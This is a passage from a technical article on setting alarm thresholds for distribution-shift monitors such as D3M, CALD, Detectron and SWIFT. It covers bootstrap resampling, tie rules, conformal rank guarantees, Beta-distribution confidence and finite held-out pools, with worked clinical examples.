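The number of rounds depends more on how long each round takes than on any statistical requirement. D3M's rounds are so fast that all its work before deployment, including training the model, took less than five minutes on the heart-disease data and less than an hour on the tissue images. Nguyen and colleagues report that the 50 training steps in one CALD round take 8.4 seconds with TabPFN and 2.8 seconds with TabICL on an NVIDIA H100 processor. With TabPFN, 50 rounds therefore take about seven minutes, and 1,000 would take 2 hours and 20 minutes.

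Calibration happens once per configuration, so two hours seems reasonable for cutting the simulation error from 3.1 points to 0.7. Shorter rounds may also work. With only 10 training steps, CALD kept at least 95% of its ability to distinguish shifted batches from unshifted ones, measured by AUROC, on 14 of 15 datasets with TabPFN and 12 of 15 with TabICL. Running 1,000 of these shorter rounds would take about 28 minutes with TabPFN, but the monitor would then have to use 10 steps in deployment as well.

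Lower nominal levels require more rounds. At α = 1% and B = 100, the simulation error is one percentage point, as large as the target false positive rate. Reducing the error to a tenth of α takes 1,900 rounds at α = 5% and 9,900 at α = 1%.

When φ takes only a few values, the error comes in jumps. For the pool with 20 disagreements among 200 inputs, the exact 95% quantile at m = 50 is 9. A designer who simulates 100 batches instead of using the binomial formula will get 8 about 46% of the time, 9 about 49% of the time, and 10 in most of the remaining cases. If the monitor raises an alarm when the count exceeds the threshold, the false positive rate is 5.8% for a threshold of 8 and 2.5% for 9. Even with 1,000 batches, the simulated quantile is 8 about 16% of the time. For a statistic this simple, it's better to use the formula.

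Nguyen and colleagues suggest testing a calibrated D3M monitor on additional in-distribution data. If it raises too many alarms, they recommend increasing the number of reference values or looking for better settings. Adding reference values reduces only the simulation error, little of which remains after 1,000 rounds. It cannot correct the error from the pool itself, which may by chance contain too few difficult cases.

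### Duplicates in the resampled batches

A batch of m draws with replacement contains m(m − 1)/2 pairs, and each pair has a 1/N chance of being the same pool input, so the expected number of duplicate pairs is

m(m − 1) / (2N).

When a batch of m = 50 records is drawn with replacement from a pool of N = 1,000, the expected number of duplicate pairs is about 1.2, and 71% of batches contain at least one duplicate. The expected number rises to 6.1 for 50 draws from a pool of 200, and to 8.1 for 128 draws from a pool of 1,000. Real batches of detailed patient records would normally contain no exact duplicates.

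Duplicates cause no particular problem for a statistic that adds up a fixed score for each input, such as the number of disagreements with a second classifier. The binomial calculation above already allows for them. Drawing an unusual patient twice simulates a real batch that happens to contain two similar patients.

Bootstrapping causes a problem for statistics based on distances between points, because it can draw the same input twice, and the distance between an input and its copy is zero. Suppose a hospital wants to detect a faulty data feed that sends nearly identical records. It uses the smallest distance between any two records in the batch as φ, so a low value should raise an alarm. With m = 50 and N = 1,000, 71% of the reference values are zero, so the 5% quantile is zero too. Distances can't be negative, so an alarm set to go off below that threshold never will.

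The distortion is milder for statistics that average over many pairs. One of the methods that Nguyen and colleagues compared with CALD uses the maximum mean discrepancy (MMD). The squared MMD is the average similarity within the reference data plus the average similarity within the batch, minus twice the average similarity between the two. Similarity is 1 for identical inputs and approaches 0 for very different ones, so duplicates raise the similarity within the batch. If the reference data are a large separate sample, this inflates the squared MMD of resampled batches by a fraction of about (m − 1)/N on average. For batches of 50, that is about 5% with a pool of 1,000 and 25% with a pool of 200. As a result, the threshold tends to be too high, and the monitor misses some shifts.

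The opposite error occurs if the monitor measures distances from the batch to the calibration pool. Every resampled input has an exact copy in the pool, so its nearest neighbor is at distance zero. If φ is the average distance to the nearest neighbor, all the reference values are zero, and any new batch without exact copies in the pool triggers an alarm. Averaging over the five nearest neighbors only hides the problem, because one of the five distances is still zero. Measuring distances to a separate set of in-distribution inputs solves it. Nguyen and colleagues do this in their nearest-neighbor comparison by measuring the distance to the support set.

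SWIFT calculates its bootstrap thresholds by drawing batches from the reference data and measuring their Wasserstein distance to the same data. This is the average distance that the values in one sample must move to turn it into the other. Because the Wasserstein distance compares whole distributions instead of individual neighbors, the copies distort the result less, but resampled batches still tend to be closer to the reference data than new ones. The difference is small if the batch is much smaller than the reference set.

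SWIFT also offers a permutation test, which avoids these copies. It mixes the deployment batch with the reference data, splits the mixture at random into two groups of the original sizes, and calculates the distance between them. Each record goes into only one group. By default, it does this 1,000 times. The disadvantage is that the distances have to be recalculated for every new batch, because the random splits include the deployment batch.

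Designers could also draw each calibration batch without replacement. This prevents duplicates within a batch, but it makes the batches too similar to one another. The variance of an average is multiplied by (N − m)/(N − 1), so with batches of m = 50 from a pool of N = 200, the standard deviation is 13% too small. When m = N, every batch is the whole pool and a deterministic statistic always has the same value. D3M draws with replacement, while Detectron's pseudocode specifies only a random sample. Cutting the pool into disjoint batches avoids duplicates and makes the batches independent, but a pool of 1,000 provides only 20 batches of 50.

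For Detectron, duplicates probably make the threshold slightly too high. A classifier that contradicts the model on one copy of a patient will also contradict it on the other, so a batch with duplicates contains fewer distinct cases to learn. Fifty draws from a pool of 1,000 include 48.8 distinct inputs on average, so the effect should be small, but with a pool of 200 the average falls to 44.3.

### Alarm at the threshold or only above it?

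In the example with 20 disagreements among 200 inputs, the threshold for a batch of 50 is nine disagreements. The false positive rate is 5.8% if the monitor raises an alarm at nine or more disagreements, and 2.5% if it does so only at ten or more. No fixed cutoff gives 5%, because 3.3% of batches have exactly nine disagreements and a cutoff must flag either all of them or none.

The choice also affects detection. If a shift doubles the disagreement rate to 20%, a batch of 50 has nine or more disagreements 69% of the time, but more than nine only 56% of the time.

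The descriptions of D3M are inconsistent about whether to raise an alarm when φ equals the quantile. The stated rule is to raise one if φ is at or above the quantile. But when Nguyen and colleagues explain why the false positive rate equals α, they use the probability that φ is above the quantile, and the pseudocode for their idealized version also uses "above". The two rules would be equivalent for a continuous statistic, but D3M's φ is a fraction of the batch, so for a batch of 10 it can take only 11 values and may equal the quantile exactly.

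Suppose again that each sampled label for ten patients has a 20% chance of contradicting the model. With 5,000 samples, φ is distributed as follows:

| φ | Probability |
|---|---|
| 0.6 or less | 1% |
| 0.7 | 66% |
| 0.8 | 30% |
| 0.9 or more | 2% |

The 90% and 95% quantiles are both 0.8. An alarm that fires at 0.8 or above has a false positive rate of 32%, while one that fires only above 0.8 has a rate of 2%. Real batches contain patients with different levels of confidence, which changes these numbers, but φ still moves in steps of 0.1. Testing the first alarm on more in-distribution data would reveal the 32% rate. Adding reference values wouldn't help, because the problem is the rule for ties.

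Larger batches reduce the difference between the two rules. For the simple monitor with a 10% disagreement rate, the false positive rates are:

| Batch size | 95% quantile | Alarm at or above it | Alarm only above it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 3 | 7.0% | 1.3% |
| 20 | 4 | 13.3% | 4.3% |
| 50 | 9 | 5.8% | 2.5% |
| 200 | 27 | 6.7% | 4.3% |

With an exact quantile, raising an alarm only above the threshold keeps the false-alarm rate at or below α, while raising one at or above the threshold gives a rate of at least α. Detectron raises an alarm only above its threshold and CALD only below its own, so both use the cautious version. The choice makes little difference for CALD because its anchor loss is continuous, so two different batches almost never have the same value.

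One can reach exactly 5% by breaking ties at random. In the example with nine disagreements, the monitor always raises an alarm above nine and never below nine. At exactly nine, it raises an alarm with probability

(0.05 − 0.0245) / 0.0333 ≈ 0.76.

The false positive rate is then 5%, and the test detects a doubled disagreement rate 66% of the time. Statisticians often use this device in proofs, but it's hard to defend on a hospital ward because two batches with identical results could lead to different decisions. A designer who dislikes this can accept the cautious rule, use larger batches or choose a statistic with more possible values, such as the one in Detectron's entropy variant.

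### The same decision as a p-value

Instead of comparing φ with a threshold, the monitor can report how unusual it is among the reference values:

p = (1 + number of reference values at least as extreme as φ) / (B + 1).

The monitor computes p = (k + 1)/(B + 1), where k is the number of the B reference values that are at least as extreme as the observed statistic φ, and raises an alarm if p ≤ α. For Detectron and D3M, "at least as extreme" means at least as high, and for CALD it means at least as low. SWIFT uses this formula in its permutation test. Suppose B = 999 and 30 of the reference values are at least as high as φ. Then p = 31/1,000 = 3.1%, and the monitor raises an alarm at α = 5% but not at α = 1%.

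The 1 added to the numerator and denominator counts the deployment batch alongside the B calibration batches. If the distribution hasn't shifted, the deployment batch is as likely as any of them to have the highest value. Without the added 1, a batch whose value exceeds all 50 of CALD's reference values would get a p-value of zero, even though one unshifted batch in 51 would exceed them all by chance.

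The p-value rule is almost the same as the quantile rule, but the two differ slightly when B is small. With 100 reference values, Detectron's rule raises an alarm when φ is above the 95th smallest. Up to five reference values may still be higher, and five gives p = 6/101, or 5.9%. The rule p ≤ 5% allows only four higher values. The p-value rule uses the full nominal level when α(B + 1) is a whole number, so 99 or 999 rounds are slightly more convenient than 100 or 1,000.

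Ties count as "at least as extreme", which makes the formula cautious. The randomized version multiplies the tied values and the added 1 by a random number U, drawn uniformly between 0 and 1:

p = (number of more extreme values + U · (1 + number of ties)) / (B + 1).

In the example with nine disagreements, 999 reference batches would include about 24 with more than nine and 33 with exactly nine. For a new batch with nine, the cautious formula gives p = 58/1,000 = 5.8%, so there is no alarm. The randomized formula gives (24 + 34U)/1,000, which is at most 5% when U is at most 26/34. That happens 76% of the time, matching the earlier calculation.

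A p-value can't be lower than 1/(B + 1). With CALD's 50 rounds the minimum is about 2%, so this rule can't raise an alarm at α = 1%, however extreme the batch. The limit also matters when a monitor tests many features at once. SWIFT calculates a p-value for each feature and offers the Bonferroni correction, which divides α by the number of features. With the default of 1,000 permutations, the lowest possible p-value is 1/1,001. At α = 5%, the corrected threshold is below that for any table with more than 50 features, so SWIFT can't flag any of them unless the user increases the number of permutations.

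## The false positive guarantee when calibration batches are independent

The p-value formula counts how many reference values are at least as extreme as the new one. The same kind of counting proves a limit on the false positive rate if the calibration batches are independent. Suppose a hospital has enough held-out patients to fill every calibration batch with different people. It computes φ on 99 such batches and then on a deployment batch. If nothing has shifted, the deployment batch is a hundredth batch of the same kind, so its value is equally likely to have any rank among the hundred. An alarm that fires only when the value is among the five highest therefore has a false positive rate of 5%.

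### The rank argument

The argument needs the B + 1 values to be exchangeable, which means that their joint distribution stays the same when someone reorders them. Independent draws from one distribution always have this property. For any B and α, the proof goes as follows:

1. Put the B calibration values and the deployment value in order, and assume for now that no two are equal.
2. Because the values are exchangeable, the deployment value has the same chance, 1/(B + 1), of taking each of the B + 1 ranks.
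3. Set the threshold at the k-th smallest calibration value, where k = ⌈(1 − α)(B + 1)⌉. The brackets mean rounding up to a whole number.
4. The deployment value exceeds this threshold when at least k calibration values lie below it, so its rank must be k + 1 or higher. There are B + 1 − k such ranks.
5. The false positive rate is therefore (B + 1 − k)/(B + 1). Since k is at least (1 − α)(B + 1), the rate is at most α.

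With B = 100 and α = 5%, k is 96 and the false positive rate is 5/101, or 4.95%. Detectron's slightly lower threshold gives 5.9%. With 1,000 batches, using the 950th value instead of the 951st changes the rate by only 0.1 percentage points.

If some values are equal, we can imagine breaking the ties at random, which makes every rank equally likely again. The limit therefore still holds for an alarm that fires only above the threshold, but not for D3M's stated rule.

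These steps don't depend on how φ is distributed. The distribution could be skewed or have two peaks, and φ could come from training five neural networks in a row.

The result comes from conformal prediction, a family of methods that replace a model's single prediction with a set of labels, chosen so that the set contains the true label with a given probability. Vovk (2012), in *Conditional validity of inductive conformal predictors*, calls the basic guarantee "almost obvious". Conformal prediction usually computes each calibration value from a single example, but a distribution-shift alarm needs a whole batch for each value, so the same guarantee requires far more data.

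Exchangeability is easy to lose by accident. Suppose a designer calibrates ten times, with 100 fresh batches each time, and keeps the lowest of the ten thresholds because it will detect the most shifts. Each threshold has an average false positive rate of about 5%, but the lowest of them has an average rate of nearly 9%. The calibration batches behind that threshold are not exchangeable with the deployment batch, because the designer selected only the calibration batches for their low values.

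### CALD's version

For CALD, Nguyen and colleagues prove that the false positive rate is at most

α + 1/(K + 1),

where K is their symbol for the number of calibration rounds. With α = 5% and the 50 rounds of their main experiments, the limit is 7.0%.

The proof assumes that the support set, the anchors and all settings are fixed in advance, that the batches are independent draws from the same distribution, and that the fine-tuning is deterministic. Each φ is then the same function of a fresh batch, which makes the values exchangeable. The main experiments don't meet the first assumption, because the researchers chose the learning rates using shifted data. The proof would also work for a monitor with random steps, such as Detectron, if each round used independent random numbers. Unrepresentative anchors might make shifts harder to detect, but they don't break the guarantee, because they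 affect the calibration and deployment values alike.

The appendix also derives a tighter limit of α on the false positive rate, but the proof has a counting error. CALD raises an alarm when φ is below the j-th smallest calibration value, where j = ⌈α(K + 1)⌉. For 50 rounds, j is 3. A value below the third smallest can have rank 1, 2 or 3, so the false positive rate is 3/51, or 5.9%. The proof includes only ranks 1 and 2, which would give 3.9%. When j = 1, the proof's formula gives a rate of zero, even though a new batch has some chance of producing the lowest value.

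The 7.0% limit is still correct. A designer who wants a false positive rate of at most 5% could use the second-smallest of the 50 values, which gives 3.9%, or run 59 rounds and use the third-smallest, which gives exactly 5% (3/60).

### One threshold can be much worse than the average

The rank argument averages over the random choice of patients in both the calibration and deployment batches. But a hospital usually calibrates once and then uses the same threshold for months. If its calibration batches happened to contain few difficult patients, the threshold will be too low that whole time.

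Bates, Candès and colleagues (2021), in *Testing for Outliers with Conformal p-values*, describe this problem for a company that buys one expensive dataset and builds a detector from it. An average guarantee describes the method's average performance across many companies with different datasets, which may not help a company with an unlucky dataset. They define a conditional guarantee that holds for at least a fraction 1 − δ of such companies. For an alarm, this means that, with confidence 1 − δ, the particular threshold the designer obtained has a false positive rate of at most α.

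For a continuous statistic, one can calculate exactly how much the true rate varies. For each calibration value, consider the probability that φ on a fresh in-distribution batch would exceed it. These B probabilities are independent and uniformly distributed between 0 and 1, whatever the statistic is. The true false positive rate is the probability that belongs to the threshold. Since the threshold is the k-th smallest calibration value, its probability is the (B + 1 − k)-th smallest of B uniform numbers, which follows the distribution

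Beta(B + 1 − k, k).

The mean of this distribution is (B + 1 − k)/(B + 1), the rate from the rank argument. *Conformal Prediction via Transported Beta Laws* (2026) notes that the average guarantee controls only this mean, while the tail shows how often a calibration produces a false positive rate well above it. *Theoretical Foundations of Conformal Prediction* (2024) explains that when values of φ can tie, the Beta distribution gives only a bound. The true rate then tends to be lower.

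With B = 100, the true rate follows Beta(5, 96), which has a mean of 4.95% and a standard deviation of 2.1 percentage points. It has a 16% chance of exceeding 7% and a 2% chance of exceeding 10%.

With B = 20, the threshold is the highest of the 20 values. Its true false positive rate exceeds r only if none of the 20 values falls in the top fraction r of the distribution, which has probability (1 − r)²⁰. For r = 5% this is 36%, and for r = 13.9% it is 5%. So one hospital in twenty would get a monitor with a true rate above 13.9%. Testing one batch a day at that rate would produce about 51 false alarms a year instead of the expected 18.

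| Independent batches | Alarm above | Average rate | Standard deviation | Rate exceeded in 5% of calibrations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | Highest value | 4.8% | 4.5 points | 13.9% |
| 50 | 49th smallest | 3.9% | 2.7 points | 9.1% |
| 100 | 96th smallest | 5.0% | 2.1 points | 8.9% |
| 1,000 | 951st smallest | 5.0% | 0.7 points | 6.2% |

With 50 rounds, CALD's own rule has an average false positive rate of 5.9%, but there is a 31% chance that a particular threshold's true rate is above 7.0%. This doesn't contradict the published limit, which applies to the average rate.

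An experiment with a spam filter shows this kind of variation. Vovk randomly split 4,601 messages eight times, each time using 999 for calibration and 1,000 for testing, with a nominal error rate of 5%. The measured error rates ranged from 4.1% to 7.7%. The limited number of test messages adds about as much noise as the calibration does, and together the two should give a standard deviation of about one percentage point.

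Bates and colleagues note that the spread of the true rate, relative to its average, is roughly proportional to 1/√(αB), so it is wider at low nominal levels. At α = 1%, even with 1,600 calibration values, there is about a 3% chance that the true rate is above 1.5%.

### Choosing a threshold with stated confidence

The Beta distribution can also be used in reverse, to find a threshold that meets a conditional guarantee. Zwart (2026), in *Conformal Tradeoffs*, does this for classifiers, choosing the least cautious threshold that still qualifies. For an alarm, the designer takes the smallest k for which

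P(X ≤ B − k) ≤ δ,

where X follows a binomial distribution with B trials and success probability α. This works because the true rate exceeds α only if at most B − k of the calibration values fall in the top fraction α of the distribution.

Suppose the designer has 100 batches and wants 95% confidence that the true false positive rate is at most 5%. Setting the threshold at the 98th smallest value (k = 98) leaves an 11.8% chance that the true rate exceeds 5%, which is too high. Setting k = 99 reduces that chance to 3.7%, so the monitor should fire only above the 99th smallest value. The average false positive rate then drops to 2/101, or 2.0%.

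The extra confidence lowers the detection rate. Suppose φ is normally distributed and a shift raises it by two standard deviations. A threshold with a true rate of 5% detects this shift in 64% of batches, while one with a true rate of 2% detects it in 48%. More calibration data recovers most of the loss. With 1,000 batches, the designer can use the 962nd smallest value, which has an average rate of 3.9%. A threshold with that true rate would detect the shift in 59% of batches.

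Even if the designer sets the threshold at the highest of B calibration values, the true false positive rate exceeds 5% with probability 0.95ᴮ. This probability falls below 5% only when B is at least 59, so CALD's 50 rounds are too few to give 95% confidence that the rate is at most 5%. For a rate of at most 1%, the same confidence requires at least 299 rounds.

Alternatively, the designer can set the threshold first and check it afterwards. Zwart recommends keeping an audit set that plays no part in calibration. The number of false alarms on independent in-distribution batches from this set follows a binomial distribution, so a standard confidence limit applies. Four alarms in 100 audit batches would show with 95% confidence that the true rate is below 8.9%. No alarms in 20 batches would show only that it is below 13.9%. Showing that it is at most 5% would require 59 batches without an alarm.

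An audit works however the designer set the threshold, even if the calibration batches overlapped or someone tried many settings. But if the monitor fails and the designer adjusts it, the next audit needs new data. Otherwise the designer could keep adjusting the monitor until it happened to do well on those batches.

### The Dvoretzky–Kiefer–Wolfowitz margin

A simpler calculation uses the Dvoretzky–Kiefer–Wolfowitz (DKW) inequality. For any cutoff, compare the share of the B reference values above it with the true probability that an in-distribution batch exceeds it. With probability at least 1 − δ, the two differ by no more than

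√(ln(2/δ) / (2B))

for every possible cutoff at once. With B = 1,000 and δ = 5%, the margin is 4.3 percentage points. So if 5% of the reference values are above the threshold, the true rate is at most 9.3%. The Beta calculation gives 6.2% with the same confidence.

The difference arises mainly because the DKW margin doesn't depend on α, so it has to be wide enough for the middle of the distribution, where the share is noisiest. With 1,000 batches, the standard deviation of the share is 1.6 points at a cutoff that half of all batches exceed, but only 0.7 points at one that 5% exceed. The DKW margin also covers every cutoff, while the Beta calculation covers only one chosen in advance, but this explains little of the difference. Vovk gives a similar margin for a single threshold, √(ln(1/δ) / (2B)), which also doesn't depend on α and is still 3.9 points.

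Using the looser margin to set the threshold would make the monitor detect fewer shifts. To be 95% confident of a true rate of at most 5%, a designer with 1,000 calibration batches would have to aim for 5% − 3.9% = 1.1%. At that rate the monitor would detect the two-standard-deviation shift in 39% of batches, compared with 59% for the exact binomial calculation. The margin also requires about 600 calibration batches before it allows any threshold, whereas the exact calculation requires 59. Vovk describes the margin as "somewhat crude" and also gives the binomial version.

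Covering every cutoff is useful when the designer chooses α after looking at the reference values, or when staff act on p-values without a fixed level. For this purpose, Bates and colleagues develop bounds that are tighter than the DKW margin for small p-values. With 1,000 calibration values and δ = 10%, one of their bounds raises a p-value of 2.5% to 3.8%, while the DKW margin would raise it to 6.4%.

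### How much data disjoint batches need

Splitting a pool of 1,000 patients into disjoint batches of 50 gives only 20 calibration values. With 20 values, the lowest false positive rate an alarm can have, unless it never fires, is 1/21, or about 4.8%.

If the designer asks for α = 1%, the formula gives k = ⌈0.99 × 21⌉ = 21, but there are only 20 values, so the monitor should never raise an alarm. Most software would still return a 99% quantile, either the highest value or a point just below it. A monitor that used this number as its threshold would have an average false positive rate of at least 4.8%, nearly five times the requested 1%.

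The amount of data needed grows quickly for stricter goals. The last column uses the batch size from CALD's main experiments.

| Goal | Disjoint batches | Inputs for batches of 50 | Inputs for batches of 128 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average rate of at most 5% | 19 | 950 | 2,432 |
| Average rate of at most 1% | 99 | 4,950 | 12,672 |
| True rate of at most 5%, with 95% confidence | 59 | 2,950 | 7,552 |
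| True rate of at most 1%, with 95% confidence | 299 | 14,950 | 38,272 |
| Standard deviation of 0.7 points at α = 5% | 1,000 | 50,000 | 128,000 |

The first four rows give the minimum needed for a usable threshold. At that minimum, the alarm fires only when a batch exceeds every calibration value, so one unusually high calibration value can make the monitor insensitive.

Smaller batches let the same pool supply more of them, but they make shifts harder to detect. The same 1,000 patients make 100 batches of 10, which reduces the standard deviation of the true false positive rate from 4.5 percentage points to 2.1. But if φ is an average over the batch, a shift of two standard deviations at m = 50 is only 0.9 standard deviations at m = 10, and the detection rate at a true false positive rate of 5% falls from 64% to 23%.

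With the bootstrap, a designer can draw 1,000 or a million batches of 50 from those 1,000 patients. But these batches share patients with one another and not with the deployment batch, so the deployment value is no longer exchangeable with the calibration values and the rank argument doesn't apply.

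## How a finite held-out pool raises the false positive rate

If the held-out pool contains only one patient and each batch is a single patient, every bootstrap batch contains that same person, so all the reference values are equal and the threshold equals them. A new patient from the same distribution is as likely to score above the first patient as below, so the false positive rate is 50%, whatever nominal level the designer chose and however many bootstrap batches they draw.

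Realistic pools cause a milder form of this error. If a pool happens to contain slightly too few difficult patients, all the reference values tend to be slightly low, while the deployment batch is unaffected. For a statistic that averages a score over the batch, the values of two bootstrap batches have a correlation of about m/(m + N) over the random choice of pool. With batches of m = 50 and a pool of N = 200, that is 0.2. The deployment value is uncorrelated with all of them, so it is not exchangeable with the reference values.

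### The size of the effect

Let φ be the average over the batch of a fixed score for each input, such as 1 if a second classifier disagrees with the model and 0 if it agrees. In-distribution scores have mean μ and variance σ². The reference values center on the pool's own average, x̄, with a variance of about σ²/m. If z is the nominal cutoff (1.645 for α = 5%), the threshold is about

x̄ + z · σ/√m.

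The average of a deployment batch centers on μ instead. The pool average x̄ differs from μ by a random amount with variance σ²/N. The pool and the batch are independent, so the variances add:

Var(φ − x̄) = σ²(1/m + 1/N).

The monitor raises an alarm when this gap exceeds z · σ/√m. Dividing by the gap's standard deviation gives

false positive rate ≈ 1 − F(z / √(1 + m/N)),

where F is the standard normal distribution function. This is an average over all the pools the designer might have drawn. For one particular pool whose average lies d standard errors below μ, the rate is 1 − F(z − d√(m/N)). One pool in twenty has a d of at least 1.645, which gives the last column below.

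| m/N | Pool size for batches of 50 | Average rate at nominal 1% | Average rate at nominal 5% | Rate exceeded by one pool in 20 at nominal 5% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 1,000 | 1.2% | 5.4% | 10.1% |
| 0.1 | 500 | 1.3% | 5.8% | 13.0% |
| 0.25 | 200 | 1.9% | 7.1% | 20.5% |
| 0.5 | 100 | 2.9% | 9.0% | 31.5% |
| 1 | 50 | 5.0% | 12.2% | 50.0% |

The false positive rate rises proportionally more at low nominal levels. When the batch is as large as the pool, the actual rate is more than double a nominal 5% and five times a nominal 1%.

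Larger batches also raise the false positive rate if the pool stays the same size. If a hospital with 200 held-out patients moves from batches of 50 to batches of 200 and recalibrates correctly, its average false positive rate rises from 7.1% to 12.2%. The mean of a large batch is close enough to μ that the small error in x̄ becomes detectable, and the monitor flags it as a shift. As m grows far beyond N, the rate approaches 50%. Larger batches may still be worthwhile because they also make smaller real shifts detectable.

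The bootstrap often makes better use of a pool than disjoint batches do, although it lacks their guarantee, which holds for any statistic. Its threshold varies less from pool to pool, at least for averages that are roughly normal. With 1,000 patients and batches of 50, one calibration in twenty has a false positive rate above 10.1% with the bootstrap, compared with 13.9% with disjoint batches. The average false positive rate is only slightly higher, at 5.4% instead of 4.8%.

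The formula allows for error in the pool's mean but assumes that its variance is correct, which is reasonable for hundreds of inputs but not for a handful. *What Teachers Should Know about the Bootstrap* (2014) shows that with samples of nine values, the spread and shape of the bootstrap distribution change substantially from one sample to the next. The paper also describes a "narrowness bias", which makes bootstrap distributions slightly too narrow on average, by a factor of √((N − 1)/N) for a mean. For a pool of 200, the difference is 0.25%. But if the designer resamples separately within groups, such as wards or age bands, N is the size of each group, not of the whole pool. With two patients per group, the bootstrap standard error is too small by a factor of √(1/2), or 29%.

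For monitors with internal randomness, the formula overstates how much a finite pool raises the false positive rate. D3M's φ varies with both the choice of patients and the random labels, but the finite pool affects only the variation from the choice of patients. If that choice accounts for half the variance of φ, the formula should use m/(2N) instead of m/N.

The effect was probably negligible in D3M's hospital experiment, where Nguyen and colleagues used batches of 200 and had a validation set of 17,208 patients. If all of them were available for calibration, m/N was about 0.012, and a nominal 5% false positive rate would rise to 5.1% even if all the variance came from the choice of patients. The increase is larger for small clinical datasets. With a pool of 120 patients, the formula gives 8.3% for batches of 50 and 15.7% for batches of 200.

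### Why more bootstrap rounds do not help

The formula doesn't include the number of rounds, B, because the error comes from the difference between the pool and the distribution it was drawn from. More rounds only make the description of the pool more precise. With m/N = 0.25, the true false positive rate varies between pools with a standard deviation of about 6.7 percentage points. The simulation error is 0.7 points at 1,000 rounds, and a million rounds would reduce it to 0.02 points without changing the variation between pools.

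In the earlier example, the two fixed classifiers disagree on 10% of all in-distribution patients, so a hospital's pool of 200 should contain about 20 disagreements. About one pool in five has 16 or fewer. If the hospital's pool has 16, the bootstrap draws from a population with an 8% disagreement rate. For batches of 50, this lowers the 95% quantile from 9 disagreements to 7, which only 4.4% of bootstrap batches exceed. But the classifiers still disagree on 10% of real patients, so 12.2% of unshifted deployment batches have more than 7 disagreements. At one batch a day, that is about 45 false alarms a year.

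The same calculation for other pools, with an alarm only above the threshold, gives:

| Disagreements in the pool of 200 | Chance of such a pool | Threshold for batches of 50 | True false positive rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 13 or fewer | 6% | 6 or lower | 23.0% or more |
| 14–16 | 15% | 7 | 12.2% |
| 17–19 | 26% | 8 | 5.8% |
| 20–22 | 26% | 9 | 2.5% |
| 23–25 | 17% | 10 | 0.9% |
| 26 or more | 10% | 11 or higher | 0.3% or less |

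The false positive rate averages about 5.6% over all pools, more than twice the 2.5% that the designer would get by calibrating with the exact 10% disagreement rate. Pools at the other end of the table give a threshold of 10 or 11, which will miss many shifts.

Nguyen and colleagues advise enlarging Φ when a monitor fails a test on fresh in-distribution data, but for the pool with 16 disagreements, this slightly raises the average false positive rate. With 1,000 rounds, simulation error has a 15% chance of pushing the threshold up to 8, which lowers the false positive rate to 5.8%. With 10,000 rounds this almost never happens, so the hospital gets the threshold of 7 and its 12.2% rate.

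Simulation error does not seem to have been the main difficulty in D3M's experiments either. Every run had 1,000 reference values, which limits simulation error to about 0.9 percentage points at the nominal level of 10%, yet some runs failed to keep the measured false positive rate below 10%. Each run also retrained the model, so the failures may have had several causes.

The fresh data from the failed test would be more useful in the pool. With batches of 50, adding 200 new patients to a pool of 200 lowers m/N from 0.25 to 0.125 and the average false positive rate from 7.1% to 6.0%.

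### A pool of fifteen documents

The formula assumes that the pool was not used to build the statistic. The first threshold in *SynthSentry* broke this assumption because it was computed from the same 15 documents as the reference statistics. The score is the distance between a document's three text features and their average in clean text, adjusted for the features' variances and correlations.

This threshold gave a false positive rate of 21% for encyclopedic, legal and clinical text, 10% for general web text, 7.8% for source code and zero for news. Lowering the nominal level from 5% to 1% should have cut the rates to about a fifth, but in the three worst domains they remained between 17.8% and 21.1%. Fifteen values contain almost no information about a 99% quantile. Even if the 15 values were independent of the reference statistics, a new value would exceed the highest of them one time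 in 16, or 6.3%.

Reusing the documents probably explains much of the remaining excess. An average lies closer to the documents that went into it than to new ones, and the estimated correlations fit those documents too well, so a new clean document tends to look unusual. Without the stabilizing adjustment that *SynthSentry* makes to its correlations, the squared distance for three normally distributed features and 15 documents averages 2.8 for the fitted documents and 4.5 for new ones.

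The bootstrap threshold from a separate pool of 100 documents gave false positive rates close to the nominal 5%. It also worked at a nominal 1%, where the rates were between 0 and 2.2%. The experiment didn't include a plain quantile of the same 100 scores for comparison, so we can't tell how much the resampling contributed. By the rank argument, using the 96th smallest score as the threshold would give an average rate of 4.95% without resampling. The test documents were mostly generated from templates, so real legal or clinical text might vary more and need a larger pool.

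### A larger pool or a wider threshold

The simplest remedy is to hold out more data, though the held-out patients can't be used to train the model. To keep the average rate below 5.5% at a nominal 5%, the pool must be about 17 times the batch size, or 850 patients for batches of 50. To guard against an unlucky pool, with 95% confidence that the true rate is below 7.5%, the pool must be about 64 times the batch size, or 3,200 patients.

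If more data aren't available, the designer can multiply the threshold's distance from the pool average by √(1 + m/N). With m/N = 0.25, the cutoff rises from 1.645 to 1.84 standard deviations of the batch average, and the average false positive rate returns to 5%. The monitor then detects a shift of two standard deviations in 56% of batches. The original threshold would detect it in 62%, but with a false positive rate of 7.1%. If the designer knew μ exactly, the detection rate would be 64% at a false positive rate of 5%.

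The wider threshold corrects the false positive rate only on average over pools. At m/N = 0.25, one pool in twenty still has a true rate above 15.5%. For 95% confidence that the rate is at most 5%, the threshold has to rise to 1.645 · (1 + √(m/N)), or 2.47 standard deviations, and the detection rate drops to 34%. A designer who needs this guarantee should therefore try to enlarge the pool first.

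The factor √(1 + m/N) also has no clear justification for statistics that aren't approximately averages. For those, the designer can simulate the error of the pool itself. *Methods to Compute Prediction Intervals* (2020) describes a general technique for this, the calibration bootstrap, which the statistician Rudolf Beran proposed in 1990. The review presents it for fitted probability distributions. Adapted to a monitor, it works as follows:

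1. Draw N inputs from the pool with replacement to form an imitation pool.
2. Build a reference distribution from the imitation pool.
3. Draw one batch of m inputs from the original pool, compute φ, and record the share of the imitation reference values that lie below it.
4. Repeat many times and take the 95% quantile of the recorded shares.
5. Use that share, instead of 95%, as the quantile level for the real reference distribution.

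The imitation pool differs from the original pool in roughly the same way that the original pool differs from the true distribution. When the statistic is an average and m/N = 0.25, the procedure should return a level of about 96.7%, so with 1,000 reference values the threshold would be the 967th smallest instead of the 950th. This matches the correction from the factor √(1 + m/N), but the designer doesn't need to know the formula.

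Beran proved that, under regularity conditions, the corrected method's error in coverage probability shrinks in proportion to 1/n² as the sample size n grows, compared with 1/n for the uncorrected method. Doubling the sample cuts the error to about a quarter instead of a half. The result applies to large samples, so it doesn't show that the correction will work well with a pool of 50.

The procedure requires a lot of computation because it builds a whole reference distribution for each imitation pool. Even 50 imitation pools with 50 rounds each would take CALD almost six hours with TabPFN, and 50 is too few to estimate a 95% quantile well. For Detectron, 100 imitation pools with 100 rounds each could mean training 50,000 classifiers. D3M is a better candidate because its rounds require much less computation.

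### Keeping the pool for a permutation test

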